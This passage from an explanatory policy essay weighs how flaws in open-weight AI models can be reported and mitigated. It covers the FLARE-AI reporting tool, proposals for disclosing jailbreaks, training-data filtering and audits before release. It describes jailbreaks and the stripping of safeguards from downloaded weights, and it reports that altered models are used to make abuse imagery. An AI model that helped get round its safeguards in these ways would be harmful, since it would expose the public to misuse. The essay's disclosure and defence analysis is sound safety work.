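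Some of these benefits extend to hosted models. NTIA notes that a way around the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, whose developers could respond centrally. A researcher who finds such a flaw in an open model can help protect people who have never used that model. However, attackers can do the same research, and copies of Llama 2 already in circulation remain unchanged. As with flaws in processors, much of the benefit goes to users of later products.

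A developer can let selected researchers study the weights before deciding on a full release. This provides some of the benefits of release while the decision is still reversible, but it also lets the developer choose who examines its model.

### Two proposals for reporting flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often does not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The systems asked for different information, and a researcher whose finding affected several companies usually had to fill in a separate form for each. They found little evidence that developers passed reports on to their competitors.

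FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool meant to solve this. The reporter describes the flaw once, by answering six required questions and any optional ones they choose, and the tool produces a report that other organizations' software can read. The reporter can keep the report or send it to a selection of developers, public AI incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. Hugging Face helped develop the tool.

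Sending a single report to the developer, the hosting site and a coordinator on the same day could be useful for open weights, because the developer is only one of the parties that can act. But the report would not automatically reach the companies running downloaded copies, since no one has a full list of them. CERT/CC had the same difficulty with its note on machine-learning classifiers. A flaw in a popular open-weight model would also probably spread to models adapted from it, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws of this kind for future work.

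The other proposal concerns jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report them, mostly under agreements that can keep researchers silent indefinitely. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

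They want developers to accept reports year-round, publish their standards for judging severity, and let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them, and notify everyone affected under a limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, it would help researchers publish.

This plan suits hosted models, whose developers can usually fix a jailbreak, as Anthropic did. With open weights, the copies in circulation would still be vulnerable when the embargo ended. Parts of the plan would still help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a set period, even without a fix, while the exact wording of the attack stayed confidential. That wording could stay unpublished for as long as necessary, like the sentence missing from the Megamos paper. The clearinghouse would also hold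 examples of attacks for training filters. Companies that run open-weight models could use these too, if the clearinghouse shared them beyond the large developers.

Keeping a jailbreak secret would protect less with released weights than with a hosted model, because anyone who wants to misuse a downloaded copy can remove its safeguards instead. Secrecy would mainly protect services that run the model for the public.

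### What developers can do before release

Developers can do little about copies of the weights after release, so the most useful measures come before it. The UK AI Security Institute rates two among the most important: keeping harmful material out of the training data and giving outside auditors full access to the model. It describes its ratings as its technical staff's best guesses and says further research could change them.

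Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep a model from ever learning it, so that removing the safeguards exposes no hidden knowledge. The institute, working with the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defenses added after training. Filtering did not noticeably weaken the model in other ways.

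Other attempts to filter training data have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues call data curation "a key intervention", but report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole technical field, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as abusive language. In one study, filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but removed many harmless documents. It is unclear whether filtering can work in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model that has never seen a subject may still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook.

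A full-access audit shows the developer what a model could do if someone altered it, before the release decision becomes final. Ordinary tests, in which an auditor only types questions and reads the answers, cannot show this. The audit does not make the model safer by itself. Casper and colleagues do not rank the measures, but they call testing altered versions of a model necessary for judging its real risks. Several of them work at the institute, so the two assessments are not independent.

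Few developers report doing this. The review looked at the documents that ten organizations published with their most downloaded language models of 2025:

| Measure | Organizations that mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing what the model can do after harmful alteration | 1 of 10 |
| Training meant to make safeguards harder to remove | None |
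| Releasing the model in stages | None |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | None |

OpenAI's gpt-oss was the exception in the second row. Some developers may have taken steps that they did not mention, and the measures they did mention may not have worked. Even so, a company choosing among these models could not have learned from most of the documents what the models might be capable of after an attacker modified them.

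Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after the developer has shown it can manage the risks. A hosted trial lets people find flaws while the developer can still correct the weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can correct only the next model. An embargo therefore makes sense during the trial, just as notice of the Switch flaw was useful while Nintendo was still building consoles.

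### Testing the comparison

**Replacement of old copies.** In the attack-and-replacement formula for unpatchable devices, harm falls as owners retire the flawed equipment. Companies that run open-weight models will probably upgrade eventually, as those owners do. Attackers will give up an old model only for a more useful one, which may also be more dangerous. Defenders can still make old copies less useful for hacking by using similar models to find and fix the software flaws those copies could exploit.

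**Physical limits on attack.** An attacker must have an iPhone in hand to use checkm8, and the owner of an industrial controller can take it off the internet. Someone with a model's weights can work in private, on a computer that the eventual victim cannot see or block. Physical obstacles arise only later, and only for some harms. NTIA stressed that information alone is not enough to make a biological or chemical weapon, which also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. There is almost no such obstacle to faking a voice or sending a fraudulent email.

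These limits can also weaken as models improve. In 2024 NTIA found that no existing model gave more help with such weapons than other sources on the internet. By August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave thought that jailbroken models might already be able to help. A finding that one model was safe enough to release is therefore weak evidence that its successors will be.

**A flaw or a capability.** A safeguard that fails is a vulnerability in the usual sense, because the model does something its developer forbids. But the underlying skill, such as finding errors in software, works as intended whether the user wants to repair the errors or exploit them. Project Basecamp's controllers had a similar problem, but a plant owner could lock one with a key and unlock it for maintenance. A developer has to decide once, for all users, which skills to leave in a released model.

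**Who bears the harm.** Most of the people at risk from checkm8 or a faulty memory chip owned the product, so a warning could help them protect themselves. The closest precedent for misused weights is Mirai, which infected cameras and used them to harm strangers while they still worked well for their owners. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The children in those images have never dealt with the developer and cannot protect themselves by updating anything. The people who make the images won't report a fault, because the model is doing what they want.
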